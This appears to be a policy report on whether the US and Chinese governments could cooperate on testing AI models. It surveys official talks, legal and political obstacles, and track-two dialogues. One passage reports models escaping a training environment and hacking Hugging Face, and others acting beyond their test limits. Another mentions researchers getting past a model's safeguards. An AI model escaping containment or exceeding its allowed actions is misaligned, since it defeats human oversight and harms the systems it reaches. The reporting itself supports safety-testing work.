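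"Best practices" is also ambiguous. Testers would take it to mean methods such as elicitation and grading. Trade officials might take it to mean how a government organises testing, for example how long before release a company hands over its model and which agency receives it. Discussing the government's arrangements would be awkward for American officials, who would be telling China about a testing framework that the American public hasn't seen. It would be easier to begin with NIST's published guidance and ask the Chinese side for something comparable.

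This would fit the advice of Brookings fellow Kyle Chan. According to EconoTimes, he said that cooperation might start with limited exchanges of non-sensitive technical information, but warned that distrust between the governments could hinder it.

### Shenzhen and the November exchange

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit and three days after Washington tightened its controls on advanced chips. Trump told NBC that they had discussed SI and thought it good to have "at least minimum guardrails", but "we didn't get into the definition" of minimum. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports the interview and adds that he said the same day that he would not allow strong regulations to control and suppress SI. Guardrails could mean rules, tests or a hotline, and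 Trump's phrase commits neither country to any of them.

Bessent gave CNBC a more definite account on November 20, after returning from China. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report, he counted an agreement on military AI among the trip's major achievements. He first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that SI makes, but later said that it should not act autonomously in "major military actions", which would leave out smaller ones. Under either wording, the agreement extends the 2024 statement beyond nuclear weapons.

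Ten days earlier, Bessent had named two subjects on which he expected the sides to exchange practices. By his account, they had now reached an agreement on one of them, human control. Reuters' report of the interview does not mention testing. It includes Bessent's view that American laboratories must keep their lead as the best defense against "dangerous" Chinese models.

It isn't clear whether the exchange due in November took place as a separate meeting. According to EconoTimes, the governments had not announced a separate date for it by November 17, the day before the APEC summit opened. Bessent had said that the Shenzhen meeting would advance the dialogue, but Reuters' account of his remarks afterwards mentions no separate session on AI and no delegation of AI officials. The simplest explanation is that the two governments counted the leaders' own conversation as the exchange, much as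 they seem to have counted the AI part of the New York trade talks. Officials may also have met without announcing it, or the exchange may have been delayed. The only participants in the November talks whom these reports name in connection with AI are Trump, Xi and Bessent, none of whom designs safety tests.

Trump and Xi expect to hold their fourth meeting of 2026 at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. Reuters expects that meeting to settle tariff cuts and the future of the trade truce, and does not list AI testing among the remaining issues. The leaders could still add it, since an instruction to exchange testing methods would take only one sentence in a joint text.

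### How far the official texts go

In the official texts, the two governments have agreed to exchange views on AI risks, but not to tell each other how they test for them. That falls short of method exchange, the lowest of the four degrees of cooperation. Bessent's statement would amount to method exchange if China accepted it and testers took part. No official on either side has publicly proposed parallel testing, joint testing or mutual access since 2023.

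Parallel testing of open-weight models doesn't require a written agreement between the governments, because CAISI and Chinese laboratories already test some of the same models. The governments could also permit their testers to compare settings and transcripts. The first public evidence of such permission might be a delegate list that includes someone from CAISI and someone from Shanghai AI Laboratory.

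## What stands in the way of governments testing together

If a tester from CAISI met one from Shanghai AI Laboratory, neither could commit their government to anything. They would also face laws that restrict sharing technology with the other country, and superiors who see AI as a race. Most of these difficulties have solutions, but the solutions work much better for comparing methods than for giving a rival access to closed models.

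### Who can commit a government

Asia Society calls the split between testers and decision-makers in both countries an "expertise-authority gap". Governing advanced AI takes technical evaluation, national-security review, industrial policy, diplomacy and political approval. Neither country has a single agency that handles all five.

In the United States, CAISI has little protection from politics. In April 2026 the White House pushed out its new head, Collin Burns, after four days because he had worked at Anthropic. Bessent runs the dialogue with a small staff at the Treasury, which has rarely dealt with AI. He has some claim to discuss testing, since the June 2026 executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, gave the Treasury a part in the framework for advanced models alongside the NSA and the domestic cybersecurity agency. The Council on Foreign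 Relations' *Assessing Trump's Executive Order on AI Oversight* suggests the Treasury got this role because it may be one of the few places with any capacity left after deep cuts elsewhere.

But CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department under Howard Lutnick, so Bessent, who leads the talks, would have to ask Lutnick to lend CAISI's testers. The two secretaries don't always agree. ChinaTechNews' *US Tightens Advanced AI Chip Export Restrictions On China* (2026), citing CNN, reports that Bessent challenged Lutnick in the Situation Room in early November, when the administration was divided over chip sales.

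Responsibility for AI is just as scattered on the Chinese side. The Cyberspace Administration clears generative AI services for release, the industry ministry handles technical standards, and two security ministries deal with cyber threats. The Foreign Ministry, which represents China in international AI talks, relies on outside experts such as those at Tsinghua and can't give orders to any of the others. Asia Society thinks that some of the officials who most influence Xi's view of AI may rarely meet an American counterpart.

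A joint two-week test of an open-weight model's hacking ability could fail even if nobody opposed it. CAISI would need Lutnick's consent, and probably the NSA's assurance that the tasks revealed nothing sensitive. The Chinese laboratory might need permission from several ministries, any of which could stall the test by not replying. If the test went ahead and showed that the model was dangerous, neither team could make anyone act on the result.

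Comparing methods is easier because it commits nobody to anything, so the testers need only permission, not the authority to make commitments. Brookings recommends that each delegation pair senior officials with technical experts from the main agencies. The United States can already draw on a CAISI-led taskforce on testing AI for national-security risks, which included more than ten agencies by May 2026, according to NIST. China could give a few of CnAISDA's members a formal testing role, which Asia Society hopes the dialogue will encourage.

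Asia Society expects even a flexible arrangement to take at least one to two years. This would not rule out joint testing, but the delay matters because the Geneva channel did not continue after the last change of president, and the next change is due in January 2029.

### CAISI's second job

NIST gives CAISI two kinds of work that are hard to combine. One is to develop guidelines and best practices for measuring the security of AI systems, which a joint test would need. The other is to assess "adversary" systems, including whether they contain backdoors and how widely other countries adopt them, and to protect American technology from burdensome foreign regulation. The five focus areas that NIST (2026) presented for the centre in March included tracking strategic competition with China and protecting American AI from adversaries.

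If a Chinese laboratory told CAISI how a Chinese developer's safeguards fail, it would be giving CAISI material for its next report on Chinese models. An American tester would have a similar worry. A tester who explained a private hijacking test to someone in Shanghai might be doing good science, but a member of Congress could describe it as helping an adversary.

CAISI could promise to keep anything it learns in a joint test out of its assessments, but its partner could not check this. The promise matters less for an open-weight model, because CAISI can find the faults by itself. Another part of NIST could lead the exchange instead. Its Information Technology Laboratory works on AI testing and standards, and the March presentation lists no task for it that involves tracking China. But CAISI has most of the government's experience with advanced models. Asia Society seems right that CAISI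 is both indispensable to any serious discussion of evaluation and politically awkward as a diplomatic counterpart.

The Chinese testers also have a conflict of interest, since Shanghai AI Laboratory's main job is to support China's AI industry. Testers with such conflicts can still compare how they grade a hacking puzzle, but they would be much less suited to holding each other's unreleased models.

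### American export law

Until June 2026, American export controls on AI mostly covered chips. The Commerce Department had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software over the internet was not an export if no technology or source code was transferred, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). A Biden-era rule would have controlled the weights of advanced models, but the Trump administration rescinded it in May 2025.

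On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign person could use two of its models, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. An American company had reportedly warned officials that researchers could get past the safeguards and reach the models' full hacking abilities. The letter covered foreigners everywhere, including Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic couldn't block only foreigners at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone. The letter was the government's first use of export controls to restrict access to an AI model, according to Lawfare.

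Commerce exempted a list of trusted partners from the licence requirement for Mythos 5 on June 26 and ended the directive on June 30, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Directive to suspend access to Anthropic models Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) also describes the restrictions on both models as lifted. But Brookings wrote two weeks later that Mythos 5 was still limited to approved American users.

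It is doubtful whether Commerce had the power to do this. Under the export rules, "releasing" controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. But Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that someone who types a question and reads the answer never sees the model's weights or code. Commerce could reply that a user who asks enough questions can train another model to imitate the answers, which amounts to taking the original.

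The essay answers with a comparison to ordinary software. The rules don't treat giving a foreigner a finished program as this kind of export, even though a skilled engineer can work back from it to the source code. An Anthropic customer has sued over the directive. The House has passed a bill that would give Commerce explicit power over remote access, and Mayer Brown takes the bill as a sign that the department doesn't already have it.

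If a Chinese team were testing a closed American model through its developer's service, a second letter like Anthropic's would end the work that day, even if the letter's legality were in doubt. A court might take months to rule on it. Moving the Chinese testers to NIST's campus in Maryland wouldn't help, because the June directive also covered foreigners in the United States. Giving them the weights would carry more legal risk than giving them access through the service, since the Harvard essay accepts that weights probably count as technology.

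Commerce could remove this risk itself. In June it exempted named organisations and their foreign employees, in a letter quoted by Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*. It could do the same for the members of a joint team, to protect the work of its own testing centre. But at present, politics would almost certainly keep any Commerce Secretary from putting a Chinese laboratory on a list of trusted partners.

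Export law is a much smaller problem for tests that use only published material. The rules exempt software that its makers have published, which should cover open-weight models and public test sets, and they make a similar exception for published information. American and Chinese teams could therefore test the same open-weight model and compare their published methods without much legal difficulty.

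### Listed institutes, the Wolf Amendment and the science agreement

The choice of partner can create a legal problem even when sharing the model would not. The Commerce Department's Entity List names foreign organisations that need a licence to receive American goods, software or technology. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a member of CnAISDA, has been on the list since 2025, and Asia Society says this would make the academy's participation awkward. The department added Z.ai, the developer of GLM-5.2, in January 2025.

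The list doesn't stop American testers from meeting people from the academy, on a panel for example, but sending them an unpublished set of test questions could require a licence. The testers could get round this by publishing the material first, if it's safe to publish, or by working with an institute that isn't listed. Commerce can add institutes at any time, so they would have to check the list before each exchange.

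The Wolf Amendment, which Congress has attached to annual spending laws since 2011, is narrower than people often assume. It bars NASA and the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy from spending money on bilateral cooperation with China, unless Congress authorises the activity or the agency certifies, after consulting the FBI, that the activity won't transfer sensitive technology or data. In the amendment's first year, government auditors found that the White House office had broken the law by spending about $3,500 on two meetings with Chinese officials. The Justice Department thought the restriction was unconstitutional when applied to diplomacy, and the dispute was never clearly resolved.

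Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, would therefore need certification before his office could help plan a joint test. The amendment's usual text doesn't name the Treasury, Commerce, NIST or the Energy Department, so it wouldn't stop Bessent or CAISI from taking part. The simplest solution is to leave the science office out.

The US-China science agreement, first signed in 1979, doesn't help much with joint testing. In December 2024 the two governments renewed it for five years, but limited it to basic research and excluded critical and emerging technologies, which Washington considers to include AI. If the agreement covered AI, testers could use its terms on sharing data and settling disputes. Because it doesn't, the two governments would need to write a separate memorandum, which they are free to do. A joint test would therefore take more work to set up, but it would still be lawful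 under the agreement.

### Secrets on both sides

American officials might not be allowed to tell China how capable a model has to be before it worries them. The June executive order has the NSA define a "covered frontier model" by a classified process. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) warns that American developers may not know beforehand whether their models qualify. The government is unlikely to give Beijing a threshold that it withholds from American companies. For a joint test, the two sides would have to agree on a separate, unclassified threshold and accept that Washington might privately use a different one.

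China's rules are broader and less predictable. A 2024 revision of the State Secrets Law requires government bodies to protect "work secrets", which are not state secrets but could cause harm if leaked. CAICT belongs to a ministry, so a cautious manager there could treat almost any unpublished test result as a work secret. The Counter-Espionage Law, revised in 2023, covers documents and data that bear on national security even if they are unclassified. The 2021 Data Security Law requires a security review before "important data" leaves the country, although regulators said in 2024 that organisations need not seek one unless the authorities have identified their data as important.

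Travel restrictions can also make joint testing harder. Chinese staff who handle state secrets need approval to go abroad, and the Wall Street Journal reported in early 2025 that Chinese authorities had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid visiting the United States.

These rules would probably cause the most trouble when the teams compare results. A Chinese tester who emails 400 transcripts to Maryland takes a personal risk that the American doesn't. Testing a public model on public puzzles would help, since the transcripts would then contain little that anyone could reasonably call secret. The teams could also meet in China or online. The best solution would be a ministry's written approval listing what the testers may send. An official dialogue has an advantage here because much depends on how officials apply the rules, and they can give approval in advance.

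### The leader's fear and the follower's

Even with every permit granted, each government may hesitate because a joint testing rule could put its own companies at a disadvantage, depending on when the rule starts. On CAISI's ability scale, GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800. Suppose the two governments agreed that no company could release a model scoring above 1,500 until both governments had tested it. American companies would probably reach that score first and have to wait while their Chinese competitors caught up. But if the agreement took effect after American models had passed 1,600, Chinese companies would have to meet a requirement at 1,500 that their American rivals had never faced.

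Both governments can see how joint tests might lead to rules. Trump wrote on social media that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and has rejected calls to slow development, according to the German Marshall Fund's *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety*. He prefers that the industry regulate itself (IANS's *Trump plans to rename AI 'superintelligence'* (2026)). His administration takes the same view abroad. Kratsios told the United Nations in September 2025 that the United States rejected centralised control and global governance of AI by international bodies. Two countries exchanging testing methods would not amount to global governance, but an official who proposed a standing body to run joint tests would find it harder to explain the difference.

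People who support AI safety work often also fear China. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in September for a slowdown so that safety work could catch up, but wrote in the same essay that a Chinese lead in AI would pose "grave danger for the US and the world" (Lim and Kok, 2026, *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*). On September 8, Bessent said the United States couldn't pause "because the Chinese won't pause".

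A paper Anthropic published in May 2026 confirmed the follower's fear for Chinese readers. In one of its two scenarios for 2028, the United States keeps a lead of 12 to 24 months and dominates the writing of AI rules and standards. In *Anthropic's Push Against Chinese AI Is Driven by Anxiety*, published in a Chinese state newspaper, Liang and Hu (2026) complained that the company had advised Washington to slow China down instead of calling for cooperation. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, Dong argues that safety terms such as "frontier threshold" have become tools of industrial policy that protect certain companies and make export controls respectable. Dong adds that access to advanced models depends more on geopolitical alignment than on safety records.

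Dong has a point about access. Anthropic shared an earlier version of Mythos with about 150 organisations in 15 countries so they could fix their software before attackers used such models. None was Chinese, and according to Brookings, Amodei refused a request from a Chinese think tank. He may have been right to refuse, given what the model could do. But a Chinese official who reads about this will wonder whether a joint test would be any different.

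Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, offers a way around both fears, and Brookings adopts it. Each side acts in "parallel", for its own reasons, and tells the other what it has learned. Neither side tests a model or restrains its companies in exchange for a concession, so there is no bargain for the leader to regret or the follower to resent. This approach suits method exchange and parallel testing well, but it can't support mutual access, in which each side opens its models because the other does.

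### Distillation and chips

A dispute outside safety testing could also stop a joint exercise. On September 8, 2026, the NSA and two other American agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "malicious campaigns" to distil American models, and said the Chinese government was probably aware of them. Lim and Kok report that China called the accusation groundless. Whether or not it is true, American officials will now find it hard to approve Chinese access to a closed model, even for a safety test. Paul Triolo, an analyst whom Brookings quotes, calls such access "politically radioactive", and Brookings recommends keeping it off the agenda entirely.

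The second dispute is about chips. On November 16 the US Commerce Department issued a rule to stop Chinese companies from renting advanced American chips in other countries. *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (Tang, 2026) reports that overseas data centres serving customers in China must identify their end users, and that chip sales to five countries with a high risk of diversion need additional licences. Singapore is one of the five, and it is also the most plausible neutral host for a joint test. A host with enough chips already installed could probably carry on, but one that had to buy more might need a licence from Washington, even though the test was supposed to be neutral.

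The broader danger is retaliation. Jay Kimmel, a former American diplomat who wrote about the dialogue for the newsletter ChinaTalk, recalls that China suspended talks on climate, military and law-enforcement matters after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, visited Taiwan in 2022, though none of those talks had caused the dispute. A joint test would be easy to cancel because no voters and few businesses back it. A researcher at Fudan University argues that the United States keeps expanding its restrictions and now uses them to seek dominance of the whole global AI ecosystem. If Beijing comes to share that view, it may see little reason to exempt the safety talks from retaliation.

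The AI talks have continued so far, and Xi still discussed AI with Trump in Shenzhen three days after the chip rule. Chris McGuire, a former Biden official who wants tighter chip controls, also thinks the controls needn't prevent cooperation on safety and should be left out of the dialogue. Since both a supporter of tighter controls and the cautious advocates at Brookings recommend this separation, it is probably workable, at least until the next serious quarrel.

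### The case against official cooperation

Sceptics in Washington argue that Beijing has every reason to talk but little reason to concede anything. Long negotiations, they say, delay changes that China doesn't want and make it look responsible in the meantime. This is a stronger objection than general dislike of China. Kimmel disagrees with it but sets it out fairly, and adds that American officials may also be content to talk and do nothing.

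The sceptics also distrust the vocabulary, since an agreement isn't worth much if both sides can sign it only because they read it differently. When Xi calls for AI that is "secure and controllable", he may mean that it shouldn't harm its users, or that it shouldn't escape the control of the Chinese state or depend on foreign technology.

The two governments' record with each other is another obstacle. In 2015 they promised not to steal trade secrets by hacking, but the promise didn't last. Neither side trusted the other to judge what counted as intent. During the dispute over a Chinese balloon in 2023, the American defence secretary tried to reach his counterpart on a crisis line, and the Chinese military did not connect the call. Critics also point to China's slow enforcement of trade commitments and to open-weight models, which nobody can withdraw once they are released. Kimmel himself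 doubts that China will accept limits while it is behind, because it seems to be building towards parity in nuclear weapons before it negotiates.

China also has sceptics of joint testing, and an American advocate of dialogue has given them one of their better arguments. Jeannette Chu, a former export control official at the embassy in Beijing, said that talks let Washington see where China's AI is going. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) quotes her as asking whether Americans want to lose the ability to understand Chinese vulnerabilities, "much less how to exploit it". A Chinese security official could cite that remark as a reason to oppose joint testing.

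Much of this is more persuasive about promises than about tests. The 2015 pledge depended on intent, which nobody could check, whereas either side can rerun a hacking test on an open-weight model. Two delegations can also agree on a communiqué while meaning different things by "controllable", but their testers will discover the difference when they have to write a task and tell a grader what counts as a pass.

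The argument that China might stall is harder to answer. China could attend meetings on testing methods for years and contribute only published papers. The United States would lose little if it kept testing on its own, and it could set a date by which both sides must present results on the same model. The sceptics' case is strongest for closed models, where the possible losses are large and Americans could not easily tell whether their Chinese partners were studying a model's safety or copying the model.

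### The case for it

Advocates agree that the two governments should talk but disagree about what they should discuss. The Brookings commentators, Mark MacCarthy and Carl Schonander, want technical experts to meet regularly about a short list of risks: hacking, weapons, and failures that could damage critical infrastructure. The experts would share testing protocols and ways of making models safer. MacCarthy and Schonander would postpone red lines and limits on releases until the two sides trust each other more. They reject McGuire's proposal for an agreement that would constrain China's AI development and modestly constrain America's, because they think it would turn the exchange into an arms negotiation. They also warn against using the talks to make China give up open-source models, which they say Beijing would see as an attempt to hold it back.

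The Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) argues that this is too little for the danger. In its view, the two governments need only a clear sense of what would happen if they lost control of an advanced model, not mutual trust. The Communist Party's first priority is to stay in power, which a rogue system could threaten by causing chaos across China. Beijing probably worries more about an American company rushing out a model than about its own laboratories, so it should want to know how Washington tests American models. The paper proposes that the governments define a "genuine security threat", set up a working group on testing and restrictions, and publish research on keeping models under control. It argues that the United States might gain from sharing some of this research even if China shared nothing, because Chinese models would become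 safer.

Recent incidents lend that argument some support. In July 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's models broke out of its training environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. Models from Anthropic, Google and Moonshot have since been caught acting beyond the limits of their tests, according to the German Marshall Fund. Both American and Chinese developers have now lost track of an agent during an evaluation.

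China may have signaled that it is open to joint testing. Before the September talks, a social media account linked to the state broadcaster CCTV set two conditions for serious discussions, according to Deccan Chronicle's *China Rebukes Anthropic, Sets Terms for Key US-China AI Dialogue*. The two sides must jointly separate real security threats from mere competition, and American companies must follow the same safety, disclosure and audit rules that Washington wants for Chinese ones. The Center for American Progress also quotes a Chinese proposal, apparently from the same post, for "joint testing and possible regulation" of capabilities that could cause serious harm. The account often signals official thinking, but no Chinese official has made the offer in public, and the word "regulation" would worry the White House.

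The second condition is easier to meet than it sounds. The Center for American Progress points out that the secret American testing framework covers leading American models but exempts Chinese open-weight ones, so Washington currently restricts its own companies more than Chinese ones. But Washington can't easily prove this to Beijing while the framework remains secret.

Chinese scholars who favour cooperation tend to propose small first steps as well. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told Lim and Kok that the incident channel doesn't require strategic trust, only an admission that both countries are vulnerable. The same is true of testing an open-weight model. A commentary published by CISS, Tsinghua's international security centre, criticises Beijing for not yet setting out a clear public agenda, which leaves Americans to write much of it. It adds that competition could overshadow the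 dialogue unless both governments do what they say they will.

People who have negotiated with China are more pessimistic about official talks than people who talk to it unofficially. Kimmel asked seven former American officials and six participants in unofficial dialogues to rate twelve topics for official talks. The former officials gave only two a better than even chance of progress: nuclear risk, and using new models to repair flaws in open-source software. The unofficial group was more hopeful about almost every topic. The survey can't settle the matter, because it covered only thirteen people, most of them Kimmel's own contacts, and each group may be generalising from its own career. But both groups thought the topics valuable, so they disagree mainly about what governments can achieve.

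Kimmel ranked biological, chemical and nuclear threats near the top when combining feasibility with value. Asia Society also suspects that these weapons may be the easiest subject for an early technical exchange, while Chinese hacking of American infrastructure makes cyber risks delicate. But test questions about weapons are the hardest to share, which complicates planning an actual test. Officials could sensibly discuss weapons in general terms and use public hacking puzzles, unrelated to either country's real networks, for the first shared test.

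### Which obstacles block which kinds of test

In the table, "blocks" means the work can't go ahead without a new decision by senior officials, and "hinders" means testers could work around the problem with time or care. The column for parallel testing assumes an open-weight model, published test materials and a comparison of results afterwards. The table omits the Wolf Amendment because it applies only if the White House science office takes part, and it omits the science agreement because that agreement doesn't forbid anything.

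| Obstacle | Method exchange | Parallel testing | Joint testing | Mutual access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Split between expertise and authority | Hinders | Little effect | Blocks | Blocks |
| CAISI's mandate to assess rivals | Hinders | Little effect | Hinders | Blocks |
| US export controls | Little effect if methods are public | Little effect | Hinders if materials are unpublished | Blocks |
| Entity List, if the partner is on it | Hinders | Little effect | Hinders | Blocks |
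| Classified US thresholds | Hinders | Little effect | Hinders | Blocks |
| Chinese secrecy, data and travel rules | Hinders | Hinders the sharing of transcripts | Hinders | Blocks |
| Fear of losing the lead or fixing it in place | Little effect | Little effect | Hinders | Blocks |
| Distillation and chip disputes | Hinders | Little effect | Hinders | Blocks |

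## How track-two dialogues work and what they have produced

Unofficial dialogues avoid some of the obstacles that governments face. A professor or a retired general doesn't have to clear a position with several agencies, and nobody will treat what they say as a promise. In September 2026, Kimmel cited a Concordia AI count of 12 such dialogues between China and the West, but didn't say when Concordia made the count. It covers the West as a whole, so some of the 12 may include few Americans.

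### How a dialogue runs

A Chinese and an American institution usually convene the talks together. Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) works with Brookings, and the China-U.S. Green Fund works with the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations. The Safe AI Forum, which exists to run such meetings, holds the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) with different local partners.

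Private donors fund the best-known dialogues. The Berggruen Institute and the Minderoo Foundation fund the Brookings-Tsinghua talks, according to China Focus. The Safe AI Forum accepts no money from corporate AI laboratories, according to the *International Dialogues on AI Safety* website. Organisers care about this because the wrong donor can discredit a dialogue. *International AI safety dialogues* (Guest, Aird and Heide, 2023) gives the example of the Pugwash Conferences, where scientists from both sides of the Cold War discussed nuclear arms control from 1957. Pugwash seems to have lost credibility in the United States because much of its money came from Cyrus Eaton, whom Americans saw as biased towards communism.

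Guest and colleagues wrote a handbook for organisers, drawing on Pugwash, other past meetings and the literature about track two. They admitted that they had little experience of AI safety dialogues themselves. But one of them, Heide, co-founded the Safe AI Forum, so their advice is at least a good guide to what one important organiser was trying to do.

The organisers of a track-two dialogue choose the participants, whereas in official talks each government chooses its own. Guest and colleagues suggest choosing people who will follow the rules but hold different views of the other country, so that the group isn't all hawks or all doves. Including participants from third countries can make a meeting look less like a contest between two countries. If the talks recur, the organisers also have to decide how many participants to replace each time, because new participants widen the network while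 returning ones know and trust each other.

Preparation includes meeting government officials. Before a meeting in Thailand in May 2024, the American members discussed their plans with the Pentagon's policy and emerging technology offices and arranged to report back afterwards, according to DefenseScoop's *Experts link up in Thailand for US-China Track 2 dialogue on AI*.

In their handbook, Guest and colleagues recommend meeting somewhere fairly neutral, such as Singapore or Switzerland, under the Chatham House rule, which lets participants repeat what they heard but not who said it. The facilitator should treat the meeting as a shared problem rather than a negotiation, and can split a deadlocked group into smaller ones. Organisers may also keep the guest list from the public, which protects participants from attack at home but denies them credit for taking part. Guest and colleagues assume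 that the governments will know who attended anyway.

The same handbook advises organisers to keep discussion conceptual and discourage members from sharing technical specifics, so that nobody gives away how to build more powerful models. This is sensible for a first meeting of strangers, but a dialogue that followed the advice strictly could never compare tests in useful detail. Testers need specifics, such as message limits, to work out why two teams scored the same model differently. Guest and Williams later offered a finer rule that sorts subjects by what a rival could learn from them.

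A dialogue may end with a joint statement, a short public summary or nothing in writing. Former officials can also visit old colleagues and "debrief over a beer", as one of the Americans in Thailand put it. A track 1.5 dialogue reaches governments more directly because officials take part. In August 2026 the Chinese Communist Party's International Department and the Asia Society held one in Beijing for about 40 people, including Chinese officials (Feng, 2026, *Third China-US Track 1.5 Dialogue held in Beijing*). It covered US-China relations in general, under the theme of "constructive strategic stability".

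### Brookings and Tsinghua

The Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue is among the oldest on AI. It began in October 2019 and had held 14 rounds by June 2026, according to *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026). The teams meet in third countries, though they met by video during the pandemic. They discuss AI in national security, which at first meant mainly military uses.

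Early on, the two teams found that they had no agreed definitions of the main terms and so couldn't understand each other's views precisely, as Brookings (2025) explained at a public event. They decided to write parallel glossaries, in which each side gives its own definitions. Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* (2024) first appeared in August 2024. It gained nine terms in March 2025 and one more in January 2026.

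The work is slow. At the twelfth round, in Munich in February 2025, the teams proposed 20 terms concerning AI risk and exchanged definitions of nine, according to Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part I)* (2025). The glossary also reflects its origins in military talks. The first entry in the Chinese team's version, Tsinghua CISS's *Interim Findings on Artificial Intelligence Terms* (2024), is "weapons", which it separates from the broader category of "weapons and equipment".

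The glossary, which Colin Kahl, one of the American members, has called shared, is more useful as a record of disagreement. Dong Ting, a Tsinghua fellow who took part, told China Daily that comparing definitions let the teams map where their perceptions of risk diverge. Testers would also need to compare definitions before writing any tasks. If one team counts a model as deceptive whenever it says something false, and the other only when it also appears to have the correct information, their graders will mark the same transcript differently.

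Members of both delegations have also written together about governing military AI in *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, a collection whose contributors include Sisson. The talks have recently moved closer to the dangers that safety evaluations measure. In Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026), a podcast recorded in Switzerland, the American members R. David Edelman and Ryan Hass said both countries worry about AI-aided hacking and biological terrorism. Edelman said Chinese counterparts were among those who had raised biology. Brookings also published a report this year on the risks from non-state actors. These publications cover vocabulary, military policy and risk, but don't offer a method for testing a model.

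### The scientists' statements

The International Dialogues on AI Safety involve more scientists than security experts. Yao, the Tsinghua computer scientist who has called for reproducible evaluations, convened the first one in October 2023 with Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Zhang Ya-Qin. Each meeting has ended with a public statement, and the requests in them about testing have become more specific.

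| Meeting | What the signatories asked for |
|---|---|
| Ditchley Park, October 2023 | Coordinated action on safety research and governance |
| Beijing, March 2024 | Red lines against AI that copies or improves itself autonomously, seeks power, deceives its creators, or helps with cyberattacks or weapons of mass destruction |
| Venice, September 2024 | Proof from developers, to their own governments, that their systems won't cross the red lines, with stricter checks above early-warning thresholds |
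| Shanghai, July 2025 | Compulsory evaluations and red-teaming, monitoring before and after release, and an international body for standards and verification |
| London, April 2026 | National capacity to test for cyberattack abilities and biological uplift, and thresholds that trigger tests before release |

IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), signed in Beijing, sets out red lines for AI, but a red line is only useful if somebody can tell when a model has crossed it. Later meetings tried to address this problem. The Venice statement, published in Noema as *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, puts the burden of proof on developers.

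The London statement is the most useful for testers. Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026) gives the full text. The signatories want each leading AI country to find out whether models give meaningful help with biological misuse to experts as well as beginners. They propose that governments get early access to the most worrying models under a graded system like laboratory biosafety levels. For hacking, governments and developers would agree on thresholds and write them into a legal compact instead of relying on voluntary promises.

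But the scientists asked each country to build its own capacity. They said the United States and China had a particular responsibility to coordinate, and they wanted countries to share signs of AI-aided attacks, but they didn't ask the two countries' testers to examine the same model or compare results. They may have been cautious, or they may have thought a country needs good tests of its own before it can compare them with anyone else's.

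Some of the people who could make the comparison already know each other. The signatories of the Venice statement include Lu Chaochao and Yang Chao, research scientists at Shanghai AI Laboratory; Sam Bowman of Anthropic; and Tang Jie, chief scientist of Zhipu AI (now Z.ai). The Shanghai laboratory helped host the 2025 meeting. In March 2026, the Safe AI Forum sent a delegation to Tsinghua's College of Artificial Intelligence for a joint safety seminar, according to Tsinghua IIIS's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026).

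### Testing weapons and testing models

The Thailand meeting took place at about the same time as the official talks in Geneva and was part of a series of meetings that began covering AI in about 2018. DefenseScoop doesn't name the convener. Its sources were Jack Shanahan, a retired general who first headed the Pentagon's AI centre, and an anonymous former senior official. Both spoke before the meeting.

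By about 2020 the members were working on definitions and a voluntary code of conduct for autonomous weapons. Shanahan recalled that the two sides misunderstood each other until they put things in writing, partly because the English word "system" tended to be translated into Chinese as "platform". They then moved on to how militaries should test and evaluate AI.

A role-play helped persuade the Chinese members that general principles weren't enough. In one version, a weapon from an imaginary country kills another country's pilot because its algorithm fails. The members quickly saw that nobody would believe the death was an accident unless the first country could show how it had tested the weapon. The group began drafting guidelines, including standards for investigating an accident and for keeping the weapon out of service until its owner had fixed the fault. The American side hoped to finish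 the guidelines in Thailand.

The members also argued about acceptable error rates. A Chinese official, who may have been joking, suggested that 75 percent safety would be enough and asked whether the harm would be "One dead American?" Conversations about thresholds can go badly even between people who have chosen to meet.

Most of this work concerns whether a weapon does what its owner intends, rather than whether a chatbot will help a terrorist. The group planned to take up chemical and biological weapons and generative AI next. It still seems to have gone further than the other dialogues described here towards producing written test procedures.

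The most direct recommendation on testing AI models came from a dialogue about trade and technology. In October 2025, former officials, academics and industry experts met in Beijing and agreed that interoperable evaluation methods, which let each side keep its own tests and still understand the other's results, were a more realistic near-term goal than uniform standards. The National Committee on U.S.-China Relations' *U.S.-China Track II Dialogue on the Digital Economy Consensus Agreement* (2025) recommends that the two governments start talks on AI safety and security focused on such methods.

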